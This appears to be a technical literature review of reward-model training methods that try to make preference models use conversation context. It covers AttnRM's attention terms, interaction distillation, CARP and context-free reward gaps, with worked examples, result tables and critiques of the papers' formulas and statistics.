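The context's share of attention rose from about 13 to 33 percent, with almost all of the gain taken from the marker tokens. This is compatible with training on raw scores, because the strength term directly raises only the scores of relevant tokens, and its effect is lost only to the extent that the shared weights raise all the other scores too. More than a third of the increase went to the last fifth of the context, where the final query usually is. The history also gained attention, but the distribution within the context shifted slightly further towards the end.

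### Two more slips, and a safer version

The formula for J above includes a factor of 1/L inside the brackets that the paper omits. Without it, the formula subtracts an average over layers from a sum over layers. If a_i is token i's score averaged over the layers, the result is

J² = L² · variance(a_i) + (L − 1)² · Z²

The second term penalises strength itself. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so J would be 31 × Z if all relevant tokens had the same positive score. The two attention terms would then add −0.5 × Z + 0.2 × 31 × Z = 5.7 × Z to the loss, and training would push Z down to zero.

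The other slip is a missing minus sign. Equation 6 of the paper has one in front of the whole objective, but Algorithm 1 does not. Gradient descent on the quantity in Algorithm 1 would favour the rejected reply, reduce attention to the relevant segments and make it more uneven. Reading the preference part of the algorithm as the usual loss, which has its own minus sign, would make that part correct, but the attention terms would still have the wrong sign. The measured increase in attention makes it unlikely that the code had either error.

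A developer can avoid the raw-score problem by adding −λ log S to the preference loss, where S is the relevant tokens' total share of attention and λ sets the term's weight. In the example, −log S is 0.86. It doesn't change when every score rises by 5, but it increases to 2.30 when only the marker's score rises. The term can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as S approaches 1. Switching the term off above some target share, perhaps 0.3, would keep the context from taking too much attention from the reply. Computing S takes little time because it requires only the last token's row of scores in each layer.

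*Attend to Evidence* (2026) uses normalised attention in a related setting, training a model with reinforcement learning to answer questions about images. It adds a loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's attention over the image and a target distribution that covers the evidence. Because the method normalises over image tokens only, adding a constant to all the image scores does not change this loss. The loss therefore controls where in the image the attention falls, but not how much attention the image receives in total. It is applied only to answers whose reward reaches a threshold.

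### From attention to a better ranking

Both attention terms have the same form for the chosen and the rejected reply, so only the preference loss can teach the model what an allergy means for satay. In the last layer, the value vectors of the context tokens are the same for both replies, so attending to them more can add a similar amount to both rewards. That amount is part of a(x), the context-only part of the reward, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The ranking changes only if the network combines information from the context with the reply, in earlier layers or in the processing after attention.

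The verifier's yes or no also gives only limited guidance. In *PairPref*, where a remembered preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in another, a relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6 percent of the pairs. Similarly, when the mother has dinner with colleagues, a verifier could easily mark her son's allergy as relevant because it came up earlier and concerns food, even though it is no longer a reason to avoid satay.

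The disparity penalty has its own side effect, which is that it can reduce the context's share of attention. Evening out the four scores in the example from 3, 1, 3 and 1 to 2 each leaves Z at 2 and brings J down to zero, so the loss falls by 0.2. But the share of "allergic" drops from 0.187 to 0.081, and that of the whole context from 0.42 to 0.32. The context's share falls whenever unequal scores are made equal without changing their average, because the softmax exponentiates the scores, and the sum of the exponentials for a given average is smallest when all the scores are equal. The penalty therefore discourages the uneven attention needed to pick out a fact that takes up two words in a long segment.

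Some evidence supports the idea that attention to the right passage matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured how badly small language models failed to retrieve a fact from a longer text, over 126,473 trials. Attention to the passage containing the fact explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the length of the text explained only 2 to 8 percent. But when no other passage conflicted with the correct one, attention explained just 2 to 10 percent. One model could lose about half its attention to the correct passage with little harm before it abruptly failed.

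These results are correlations, and the models weren't scoring replies. If reward models behave similarly, extra attention to the relevant passage should help most when a conversation contains conflicting details, such as a budget of £500 that the user later raises to £900. It should help little once that passage already gets enough attention.

### Results

Dou and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using AttnRM and several competing reward models. They used HH-RLHF for the dialogue tasks and Reddit posts with pairs of summaries for summarisation. GPT-4o then compared the policies on 100 test prompts per task, with the replies in random order. The table gives wins, ties and losses for the AttnRM policy, followed by its win rate.

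| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 36–44–20 (64%) | 38–40–22 (63%) | 62–9–29 (68%) |
| Standard, with a KL penalty | 31–46–23 (57%) | 32–45–23 (58%) | 59–14–27 (69%) |
| WARM | 29–53–18 (62%) | 24–58–18 (57%) | 47–11–42 (53%) |
| LSAM | 33–46–21 (61%) | 19–67–14 (58%) | 50–8–42 (54%) |
| DPO | 54–29–17 (76%) | 45–29–26 (63%) | 81–13–6 (93%) |

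WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and LSAM softens the training labels to reduce the effect of noisy ones. The AttnRM policy won more often than it lost in every comparison, but each comparison used 100 prompts, so the narrower wins could easily be due to chance.

Dou and colleagues attribute the strong result on summaries to the task's greater need for attention to the context. The WARM and LSAM results make this explanation less convincing. Neither method specifically targets attention to the context, yet their policies came close to AttnRM's on summaries, the task on which the standard reward model did worst. Reducing noise in the reward may therefore have mattered as much as attention to the post. The context for a summary is also a single post, so the task doesn't test attention to conversation history.

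The attention terms can be combined with both other methods. Policies trained with WARM plus the attention terms beat those trained with WARM alone, with win rates of 62, 60 and 61 percent on the three tasks. Adding the terms to LSAM gave win rates of 58, 60 and 63 percent against LSAM alone. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the attention terms than the WARM and LSAM rows in the table do.

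The judge's instructions are a weak point. GPT-4o is told to assess the potential harm of the two replies and to consider their negative impact on the user and society, even when the replies are summaries of Reddit posts. It isn't clear how well a win under these instructions indicates that a summary is accurate.

On preference pairs from other sources, the improvement is small but consistent. These are accuracies for reward models trained on HH-RLHF.

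| Test set | Standard | WARM | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.21% | 62.55% | 62.59% |
| SHP | 52.05% | 53.19% | 53.97% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.24% | 57.03% | 58.08% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.68% | 67.41% | 68.31% |
| Average | 58.80% | 60.05% | 60.74% |

AttnRM ranks about two more pairs in a hundred correctly than the standard reward model, and WARM gets most of the same gain without an attention term. On SHP, all three are only slightly better than guessing. On unfamiliar prompts from the Alpaca Farm set, AttnRM's policy had 31 wins, 49 ties and 20 losses against the standard reward model's policy.

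The difference is larger in the edited conversations. When the user's question was changed from one about a plant-based diet to one about her environmental impact, AttnRM lowered the old reply's reward from 2.89 to 1.57, while the standard reward model hardly changed it. The reward should fall, but part or all of the drop could come from a(x).

In the laptop conversation, the standard model's reward for the gaming machines rose when the laptop's purpose appeared only in the history, while AttnRM's barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.41. This would be expected if AttnRM uses the purpose given in the history, but also if it gives little weight to the wording of either request. Two hand-picked cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

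Dou and colleagues do not report AttnRM's results on two more telling tests, deletion of the context and the RPR preference reversals, both of which they had used to diagnose the standard reward model. It is therefore unknown whether AttnRM lowers the 81 percent failure rate on reversals.

### Ablations and coefficients

Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. They compared the policy trained with each version to the policy trained with the standard reward model, using prompts from HH-RLHF and unfamiliar prompts from a mixture of the SafeRLHF and Oasst1 datasets.

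| Version of AttnRM | HH-RLHF prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No strength term | 23.5–57–19.5 (55%) | 23–57.5–19.5 (54%) |
| No disparity term | 27.5–51–21.5 (56%) | 35–43.5–21.5 (62%) |
| No verifier, all context tokens | 21–63.5–15.5 (58%) | 27–57–16 (63%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B as verifier | 28.5–54.5–17 (63%) | 24.5–61–14.5 (63%) |
| GPT-4o as verifier | 37–42–21 (64%) | 35.5–45.5–19 (65%) |

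The strength term seems to account for most of the improvement, since removing it leaves the policy only slightly ahead of the baseline. The value of the verifier is less clear. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the policy has 16 more wins than losses per 100 comparisons on HH-RLHF prompts and 16.5 more on unfamiliar ones, compared with 5.5 and 11 without a verifier. With Llama, the margin is 11.5 on HH-RLHF prompts but 10 on unfamiliar ones, slightly below the version that rewards attention to the entire context. A developer who can't afford to run GPT-4o on every segment might do nearly as well without a verifier.

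The win rates for different coefficients follow the same comparison with the standard reward model.

| β, with γ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF prompts | 57% | 58% | 64% | 62% | 58% |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 58% | 62% | 65% | 63% | 55% |

| γ, with β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF prompts | 55% | 59% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
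| Unfamiliar prompts | 61% | 63% | 65% | 64% | 62% |

Every setting beats the baseline, which suggests the method is stable. Dou and colleagues warn that a much larger β makes the policy worse than one trained with the standard reward model, because the reward model then gives too little weight to the quality of the reply. Their results don't fully support this, since the policy still wins more often than it loses at β = 2, the highest value in the chart.

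The main results use the setting that scored best in both tables, and the paper describes no separate prompts for choosing it. Picking the highest of nine noisy results tends to overstate the real effect. The other eight settings average 59 percent on HH-RLHF prompts and 61 percent on unfamiliar ones. These averages are a more cautious estimate of how the method would perform on new data.

### Limits and later work

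All the experiments use a single base model with 8 billion parameters, which Dou and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. GPT-4o both selected the relevant segments and judged the policies, so AttnRM may have learned something about GPT-4o's criteria for importance. The variant with Llama as verifier reduces this concern, because its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was almost as high.

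No independent replication seems to exist. Zang, who also trains a reward model's attention, compares his method with WARM and several others but not with AttnRM. Tang and colleagues found that existing reward models have a similar weakness on long inputs, where their attention failed to connect the reply with the critical passages. They attributed this to the models' focus on general qualities of a reply, such as helpfulness and safety, and addressed it with the staged training on long inputs, without an attention term.

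Later attention objectives mostly train the policy. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) uses the advantage, which is positive when a reply did better than expected, to multiply a measure of how far the policy's attention has moved. Training then moves attention towards the pattern behind successful replies and away from the pattern behind poor ones. This doesn't require a verifier to mark relevant passages, but it needs a reliable reward, so it can't fix a reward model that ignores the conversation. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) trains a separate model to score the policy's attention and hidden states.

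*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to AttnRM, shares six authors with it but drops the attention term. It traces the neglect of context to training pairs in which the choice of the better reply hardly depends on the conversation. It adds a term that encourages the reward itself to vary with the context when the reply stays the same. This avoids the assumption that more attention leads to better use of the conversation.

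A simple control would test that assumption for AttnRM. A developer could train one reward model with the attention terms on the verifier's segments and another with the same terms on random segments of the same total length, then compare them on preference reversals that depend only on the history. If both did equally well, the benefit would have to come from something other than finding the relevant passage.

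## Copying attention patterns from a bidirectional model

AttnRM needs a language model to mark the relevant passages before training can start. Interaction distillation skips this step and trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller, bidirectional model that reads both replies at once. *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A later version of the paper lists Zang as the only author.

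In tests, average accuracy on unfamiliar preference pairs rose from 64.8 percent with a standard reward model to 68.1 percent with one that learned to copy a bidirectional model's attention. This gain is hard to attribute to better use of the conversation, because most of the attention that the reward model learns to copy has no effect on how it scores a reply.

### One attention map in four blocks

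The teacher, or model being imitated, is DeBERTa-large, an encoder from the BERT family with roughly 400 million parameters. Zang and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. For each preference pair, the teacher reads the context with the chosen reply, followed by the context again with the rejected reply, and every token can attend to every other.

In the sauce example, suppose each sequence has only two tokens, one from the context and one from the reply. The chosen sequence is "allergic" and "ginger", and the rejected one is "allergic" and "satay". The teacher's attention map might look like this (the numbers are invented). Each row shows how one token distributes its attention, so the row adds up to 1.

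| Attention from | allergic (chosen) | ginger | allergic (rejected) | satay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allergic (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ginger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| allergic (rejected) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| satay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The map splits into four two-by-two blocks. The top left block, A_cc, contains attention within the chosen sequence, and the bottom right block, A_rr, contains attention within the rejected one. The top right block, A_cr, contains attention from the chosen sequence to the rejected one, and the bottom left block, A_rc, contains attention from the rejected sequence to the chosen one.

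A standard reward model has nothing to match most of this. The causal mask removes the upper triangle of the two within-sequence blocks, and the between-sequence blocks don't exist because the model processes the replies separately. Zang and colleagues fill the gaps with simulated maps. They run the reward model on each sequence as usual, take the queries Q and keys K that it computes, and combine them without a mask:

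S_cc = softmax(Q_c K_cᵀ / √d), S_rr = softmax(Q_r K_rᵀ / √d)

S_cr = softmax(Q_c K_rᵀ / √d), S_rc = softmax(Q_r K_cᵀ / √d)

The subscripts c and r stand for the chosen and rejected sequences, and d is the dimension of the vectors. The formulas leave out attention heads, although the teacher and the reward model have different numbers of them. Averaging each model's attention maps over its heads is the simplest way to make the maps comparable.

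### The loss

The full loss adds the distance between the two sets of maps to the preference loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ) + η · D

D = (1/4K) Σ [ ‖A_cc − S_cc‖ / l_c + ‖A_rr − S_rr‖ / l_r + ‖A_cr − S_cr‖ / l_c + ‖A_rc − S_rc‖ / l_r ]

Here l_c and l_r are the lengths of the two sequences, η sets the weight of the new term, and the sum covers the top K layers of both models. The default is K = 1, which pairs the last layer of one with the last layer of the other. (The printed limits of the sum would include K + 1 layers, but the text makes clear that K = 1 means the last layer only.)

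The distance is a plain L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Its gradient with respect to the map stays the same size as the maps approach each other, whereas the gradient of the squared norm would shrink.

Suppose the reward model spreads its attention evenly, so every simulated entry is 0.5. In the bottom right block, the differences from the teacher are −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. Their squares add up to 0.20, so the norm is 0.45, and dividing it by the length of 2 gives 0.22. The other three blocks give 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40, and D is the average of all four, 0.30. For matrices, the same notation can mean the largest singular value, which would make the norm of the bottom right block 0.40 instead of 0.45.

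The example also shows that the formulas are flawed, because the simulated maps can never match the teacher's. The teacher applies one softmax across both sequences, so a row of A_cc and the matching row of A_cr add up to 1 together. The reward model applies a separate softmax to each block, so each simulated row adds up to 1 by itself. In the bottom left block, where the teacher's entries are all 0.1, evenly spread attention is already the closest possible match, at a distance of 0.40. No choice of queries and keys could bring D for the whole example below 0.25, so at least five sixths of the 0.30 is error that training cannot remove.

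The mismatch also distorts the proportions that the reward model learns. In the bottom right block, the reward model gets closest to the teacher's 0.2 and 0.6 with shares of 0.3 and 0.7, but the teacher's own proportions are 0.25 and 0.75. A developer can avoid this by rescaling each row of the teacher's blocks to add up to 1, or by having the reward model, like the teacher, use one softmax over both sets of keys.

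### What the loss can change

The simulated maps are not used to compute the reward. At inference, the causal mask still applies, and the reward model scores the satay recipe without access to the other reply. Zang and colleagues write that the teacher's maps guide training as if the two sequences had already interacted during encoding. Their description applies to the training target, not to inference.

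If both sequences have 400 tokens, about three quarters of the target concerns missing connections. The four blocks contain 640,000 entries, and the causal mask leaves 80,200 usable entries in each sequence, or 160,400 in total. In the small example, the teacher's 0.6 from "allergic" to "satay" is unusable because "satay" comes later, but the 0.6 from "satay" back to "allergic" is usable.

With K = 1, the useful part is even smaller, because in the last layer only the last token's row of attention can affect the reward. That is one of 400 rows in each within-sequence block. The mask doesn't change this row, so the simulated attention there is the model's real attention.

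The last token's row may not have a good target either. BERT-style classifiers usually read their answer from the first token. If the teacher does too, fine-tuning on SNLI shapes its last layer mainly through the first token's attention. The reward model's first token can't copy that attention because it can attend only to itself, and its last token would copy a row that the teacher didn't use for its answer.

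The other rows can still affect the reward indirectly. All tokens in a layer share the same query and key projections, and the gradient also changes the hidden states in earlier layers. To make the query for "allergic" match the key for "satay", the network may have to represent both words as related to peanuts. This could make it easier for an earlier layer to learn attention from "satay" to "allergic", which the mask allows. Interaction distillation therefore constrains the model's representations but adds no new route for information from the conversation.

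The name "interaction distillation" comes from research on search engines, where the copied interactions have a more direct use. *ERNIE-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to train a fast retriever, which compares one vector for the question with one for the passage. Its teacher, ColBERT, uses the same encoder but compares individual tokens. The retriever learns to reproduce ColBERT's scores across a set of passages.

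A separate loss in *ERNIE-Search* does copy attention, by matching ColBERT's token-by-token products to the attention map of a cross-encoder, a model that reads question and passage together. ColBERT calculates its relevance score from those products, whereas a reward model's output doesn't depend on the simulated products. Lu and colleagues also doubted that a model with simple interactions could learn everything from one with richer interactions, so they used ColBERT as a step between the two. A reward model has no such intermediate step.

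### Different tokenizers and long conversations

Subtracting one attention map from another requires both to cover the same tokens in the same order. DeBERTa and Llama use different tokenizers, so "peanuts" might be one token for the teacher and two for the reward model. Zang and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they aligned the tokens, and refer to supplementary material for implementation details. Alignment was easier for Lu and colleagues because their cross-encoder and retriever both came from the ERNIE 2.0 family.

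A developer can convert both maps from tokens to words. If a word has several tokens, the developer adds up the attention that goes to them, since each gets part of the word's share. The developer then averages the tokens' rows to get the attention coming from the word, which keeps the total at 1. The two models use different start and end markers, so these need a separate rule.

The main text does not discuss long dialogues either. BERT, which Zang and colleagues also tried as a teacher, accepts at most 512 tokens, and DeBERTa was pretrained on sequences up to that length. The context counts twice towards this limit, so with two 100-token replies it can have at most 156 tokens, before adding any markers. With the same replies, a 300-token context would need 800 tokens.

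Cutting off the end of such an input removes the rejected reply, and cutting off the beginning removes the history from the chosen sequence. DeBERTa's relative positions allow longer inputs, but SNLI consists of pairs of short sentences, so fine-tuning on it does not train the teacher to connect a reply with something said ten turns earlier. An encoder with a longer window, fine-tuned on longer inference examples, would be a more suitable teacher for multi-turn reward models, but the paper does not test one.

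The loss also weakens as sequences get longer. Two rows of attention shares can differ by at most √2 in the L2 norm, so each of the four terms is at most √(2/l) for l tokens. This limit is 0.07 at 400 tokens and 0.035 at 1,600. A reward model that gives both replies the same score has a preference loss of 0.69, about ten times the limit at 400 tokens.

Zang and colleagues tried seven values of η from 0.2 to 10. Benchmark accuracy was highest at 0.8 and win rate was highest at 1, with stable results between 0.4 and 1. They conclude that distillation is about as important as preference modelling. But the two terms have different scales, so a coefficient near 1 doesn't mean that they contribute equally. Zang and colleagues also tried values of K from 1 to 24 and found that supervising only the last layer worked best. They attribute this to the two models' different depths. They chose η and K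 on the same tests that they used for the ablations.

Training takes about 5 percent longer per batch and uses 3 percent more GPU memory, while inference needs no extra time or memory. But training memory would rise on long conversations because the attention maps grow with the square of the length. At 2,000 tokens per sequence, the four blocks together have 16 million entries per attention head.

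### Results

Zang and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to train policies with PPO. GPT-4o compared these policies with others in five rounds of 100 samples. The table gives the average wins, ties and losses per round for the policy trained with interaction distillation, and its win rate.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 37–39–24 (61%) | 42–36–22 (66%) | 49–21–30 (62%) |
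| Adaptive margins | 41–32–27 (60%) | 47–27–26 (64%) | 42–29–29 (59%) |
| Label flipping | 43–30–27 (61%) | 49–22–29 (63%) | 51–13–36 (59%) |
| WARM | 29–50–21 (58%) | 47–21–32 (59%) | 48–12–40 (55%) |
| InfoRM | 25–56–19 (57%) | 38–34–28 (58%) | 39–26–35 (53%) |
| DPO | 40–34–26 (61%) | 50–35–15 (77%) | 83–9–8 (91%) |

Adaptive margins require a larger score gap for some pairs than for others, label flipping corrects labels that are probably wrong, and InfoRM limits how much information the reward model can keep about its input. The interaction distillation policy won more often than it lost in every comparison, but it led WARM and InfoRM by much less than it led the standard reward model.

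The paper reports that all differences between groups are significant at the 5 percent level in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, but its main text does not say whether the tests used round averages or individual judgments. If they used averages from the five rounds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so only a one-sided test could reach 5 percent. If they used individual judgments, the summary result against InfoRM would be 195 wins to 175 losses over 500 different prompts, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time.

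The accuracy results cover two parts of RMB and four of RewardBench.

| Test | Standard | WARM | InfoRM | Interaction distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness | 56.63 | 56.84 | 58.90 | 59.07 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.71 | 57.58 | 56.02 | 57.11 |
| Chat | 90.03 | 91.02 | 91.45 | 92.23 |
| Chat Hard | 49.99 | 52.98 | 53.12 | 54.56 |
| Safety | 74.21 | 77.42 | 79.12 | 78.34 |
| Reasoning | 61.42 | 63.44 | 62.90 | 67.23 |
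| Printed average | 64.83 | 66.83 | 66.92 | 68.08 |

The average improves by 3.25 points over the standard reward model and by 1.16 over InfoRM. Reasoning accounts for almost a third of the gain over the standard model, while helpfulness on RMB hardly changes. A lead of about one point over the other methods can't establish that attention is a more fundamental limitation than noisy data, although Zang and colleagues present it as evidence for this. The methods also differ in how much they change training, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. These tests don't isolate the conversation history, so the reward model may have become a better judge of replies without making more use of earlier turns.

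### Ablations and a probable misprint

Zang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by changing the teacher and removing terms from the loss. The first two columns give the policy's win rate against the standard reward model's policy, in percent. The last two give the change in average RMB accuracy, as printed and as calculated from the paper's results.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | RMB change, printed | RMB change, recalculated |
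|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.66 | 65.63 | – | – |
| DeBERTa without SNLI | 54.14 | 61.33 | −2.06 | −1.56 |
| BERT with SNLI | 60.74 | 65.23 | −0.11 | +0.40 |
| BERT without SNLI | 54.92 | 62.09 | −1.71 | −1.21 |
| No within-sequence terms | 52.45 | 57.23 | −1.48 | −0.98 |
| No between-sequence terms | 58.44 | 62.98 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

Removing the within-sequence terms lowers the win rates most, by 8.3 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the between-sequence terms. Zang and colleagues infer that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing tokens across replies. But the within-sequence blocks also contain attention within the reply, so the ablation doesn't show that losing attention to the prompt causes the larger drop.

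Part of the between-sequence target is redundant, which may help explain its small effect. Under the causal mask, context tokens have the same queries and keys in both sequences. In the example, the simulated row for "allergic" in S_cr is therefore identical to its row in S_rr. The same is true of every context token, so only the rows for reply tokens add new information. If the context is three times as long as the replies, three quarters of the simulated between-sequence rows are duplicates.

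Fine-tuning the teacher on SNLI also makes a clear difference. Without it, a DeBERTa teacher gives the reward model no gain on RMB over standard training, although the policy still wins more often than it loses. BERT does about as well as DeBERTa when both are fine-tuned on SNLI. These results suggest that the training task matters more than the choice of encoder. However, they don't include a control with random or uniform attention maps, which would show how much of the benefit comes from adding any constraint at all.

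Every printed RMB change is about half a point lower than the paper's accuracies imply. A single misprint could explain this, since all the printed changes would be correct if the full method's accuracy on RMB helpfulness were 58.11 percent instead of 57.11. The average across the six tests would then rise to about 68.25 percent, and the method would beat WARM on both parts of RMB, both of which match the paper's text. The correct value is therefore probably 58.11, though only the underlying results could confirm it. Separately, WARM's average is printed as 66.83 but should be 66.55.

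Zang and colleagues also combined interaction distillation with three of the other methods. Adding adaptive margins, label flipping or weight averaging improved the win rates by 1.0 to 1.6 points and RMB accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points (calculated from the printed accuracies). The size of the RMB gains is surprising, because adaptive margins alone scored half a point below the standard reward model on RMB but added 2.5 points when combined with interaction distillation. Repeated training runs would show whether the methods reinforce each other.

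### Assumptions compared with AttnRM

Dou and colleagues assume that a language model can identify the passages that matter for a preference pair, and that the last token should attend to them strongly and evenly. Zang and colleagues need no such labels, but they assume that attention learned from comparing sentences also suits judging replies. Their target covers every token and can move attention towards the reply as easily as towards the context. It uses normalised shares, so adding a constant to all the raw scores doesn't lower the loss, whereas in AttnRM it does. However, AttnRM trains the last token's attention, which the reward model actually uses. The teacher's training task may also suit many conversations poorly. "My son is allergic to peanuts" and a recipe for satay don't contradict each other as statements, so training on SNLI is unlikely to teach a model to connect them. AttnRM's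 verifier can mark the allergy as relevant by drawing on the fact that satay contains peanuts.

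## Auxiliary objectives that tie the reply to its context

A reward model can attend to the right passage and still rank the replies wrongly. Some researchers therefore apply the extra training signal to the model's scores or internal representations rather than to its attention. They reconstruct the prompt from the reply, estimate how much of the reward gap between two replies would remain under other prompts, contrast two contexts for the same reply, or limit the information that the model keeps about its input. The first two methods have raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2 to 10 points. However, no experiment with these objectives isolates a reward model's use of conversation history, and a model can satisfy each of them and still prefer a reply that recommends satay to the allergic child.

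### Recovering the prompt from the reply

If a reply addresses a request, a reader can often guess the request from the reply. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training signal with a method called CARP. CARP first trains a decoder to predict a representation of the prompt from a representation of the reply.

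1. Run the reply through Llama 3 8B and convert the result into a sparse code u. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes hidden states with a few active features, does the conversion and keeps 192 features.
2. Run the prompt through the same model and take the last token's hidden state in layer 14 as the target t.
3. Fit a matrix L and a vector b so that Lu + b comes as close as possible to t across the training examples.

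The alignment score is the squared error of the prediction, so a low score means that the reply leads back to its prompt:

s(x, y) = ‖L·u(y) + b − t(x)‖²

The decoder's training data contain 20,000 prompts with four replies each, three of them from different language models. Replies to the same prompt share what the prompt asked for but differ in padding and flattery, so a decoder that has to fit all four should rely on the shared part. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that a reply's representation is the sum of a part for the prompt's intent and an independent part for everything else. Independence is doubtful for real replies, because a request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a date.

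In a test of the decoder, GPT-4o mini rewrote 300 preferred replies, making half longer and half more flattering without changing the facts. The original scored better than its rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one reply each reached only 83.3 percent, so training on several replies to the same prompt helped more than training on the same number of replies to different prompts.

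However, the score picked the chosen reply over the rejected one in 48.7 percent of cases, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the score adds a signal that the preference labels don't contain. It also means that the score doesn't show which of two on-topic replies is better. A reply that suggests satay and one that suggests soy with ginger both point back to a question about sauce, and neither reveals that the child has an allergy.

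Even the 87.7 percent may owe little to the prompt. If p₁ and p₂ are the decoder's predictions for two replies, the difference between their scores is

s₁ − s₂ = ‖p₁‖² − ‖p₂‖² − 2t·(p₁ − p₂)

The first two terms depend only on the replies. If padding usually makes the predicted vector longer, the original reply could beat the padded one under any prompt. Scoring the same pairs with prompts taken from other examples would show how much the result depends on the correct prompt.

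### How the alignment score changes training

The score enters the preference loss as an offset:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) + k·δ ), with δ = s(x, y_chosen) − s(x, y_rejected)

When the prompt is easier to recover from the chosen reply than from the rejected one, δ is negative, and the reward model must produce a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. At a gap of 1.2, the slope of the loss is 0.23 without the offset, 0.45 with an offset of −1, and 0.10 with an offset of +1. The offset therefore penalises small reward gaps where the score agrees with the label, and gives less weight to pairs where it disagrees. The trained reward model runs without the decoder.

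The actual offsets are far larger than 1, because k is 32,000 for a 2B Gemma model and 64,000 for a 9B one. At 64,000, a score difference of 0.0001 shifts the gap by about 6 points. In the paper's example, a reply about tacos scores 0.7713 and its padded rewrite scores 0.7767, which shifts the gap by 346 points. With offsets this large, the slope stays near 1 if δ is negative, however well the model already ranks the pair, and near 0 if δ is positive.

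Refusals need an exception because the decoder treats declining a harmful request as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore return to the ordinary loss when δ exceeds 0.005, which happens in about 7 percent of the pairs. For the 2B model, raising the threshold to 1, which in practice removes the exception, gives a RewardBench accuracy of 66.8 percent, well below the standard model's 72.5. Accuracy is 74.5 percent with the threshold at 0.005 and 73.9 percent at 0, where every pair with a positive δ gets the ordinary loss, so most of the gain over the standard model comes from the pairs where score and label agree.

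The table compares CARP with a standard reward model and with Lu and colleagues' own implementation of training on borrowed replies. The average is weighted by the number of pairs in each category.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, standard | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| 2B, borrowed replies | 96.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
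| 2B, CARP | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |
| 9B, standard | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| 9B, borrowed replies | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| 9B, CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

CARP improves on the standard model at both sizes, but borrowed replies do better at 2B. Lu and colleagues chose k based on its RewardBench results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

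Two rewriting tests relate more closely to context. In 50 percent of cases, the 9B standard model ranked a long reply that stayed on topic above one that drifted, compared with 64 percent for CARP. When two versions differed only in length, the standard model appears to have ranked the longer one higher about three times out of four, while CARP showed almost no length bias. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 48.3 to 49.9 percent.

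A control with shuffled scores, where each pair receives the δ of another pair, would help explain these gains. The loss would have the same shape but no information about prompts, so any remaining improvement would come from the change in the loss rather than from better use of the prompt.

CARP needs no human labels beyond the preference pairs, and the decoder trains in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. The most obvious way for a reply to score well without showing better judgment is to repeat the question. A reply that begins "You asked for a sauce, and your son is allergic to peanuts" but then gives the satay recipe provides the decoder with more of the context than a single line about soy and ginger. Lu and colleagues don't test such replies. They warn that the score can favour replies that are on topic but factually wrong, and note that they worked mainly with single-turn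 prompts.

### Estimating the prompt-free part of a reward gap

Mao and colleagues ask how much of a reward gap would remain if the same two replies answered other prompts. Their context-free gap is the number that must be subtracted from the reward gap to make the average preference one half. They derive it from an argument about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

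The argument treats preferences as random yes-or-no labels. Let Z be the label that the prompt-related part of the reward would give to a random example, F the label from the prompt-free part, and W the label from the whole reward. V is the label from the whole reward's preference after averaging over prompts. A good split should satisfy

I(Z; V) = 0 and I(F; V) = I(F; W)

The first condition requires that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the average preference, and the second that the prompt-free preference carry no information about the particular prompt. A useless split also satisfies both, because Z and F are constant when the prompt-related gap is infinitely large and the prompt-free gap is infinitely negative. Mao and colleagues exclude this split by requiring the one with the most uncertain Z. They prove that the one-half rule gives an optimal split, but not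 that it is the only one.

Training therefore never has to calculate mutual information. It only has to find the number m for which

Σ w_i · σ(gap_i − m) = ½

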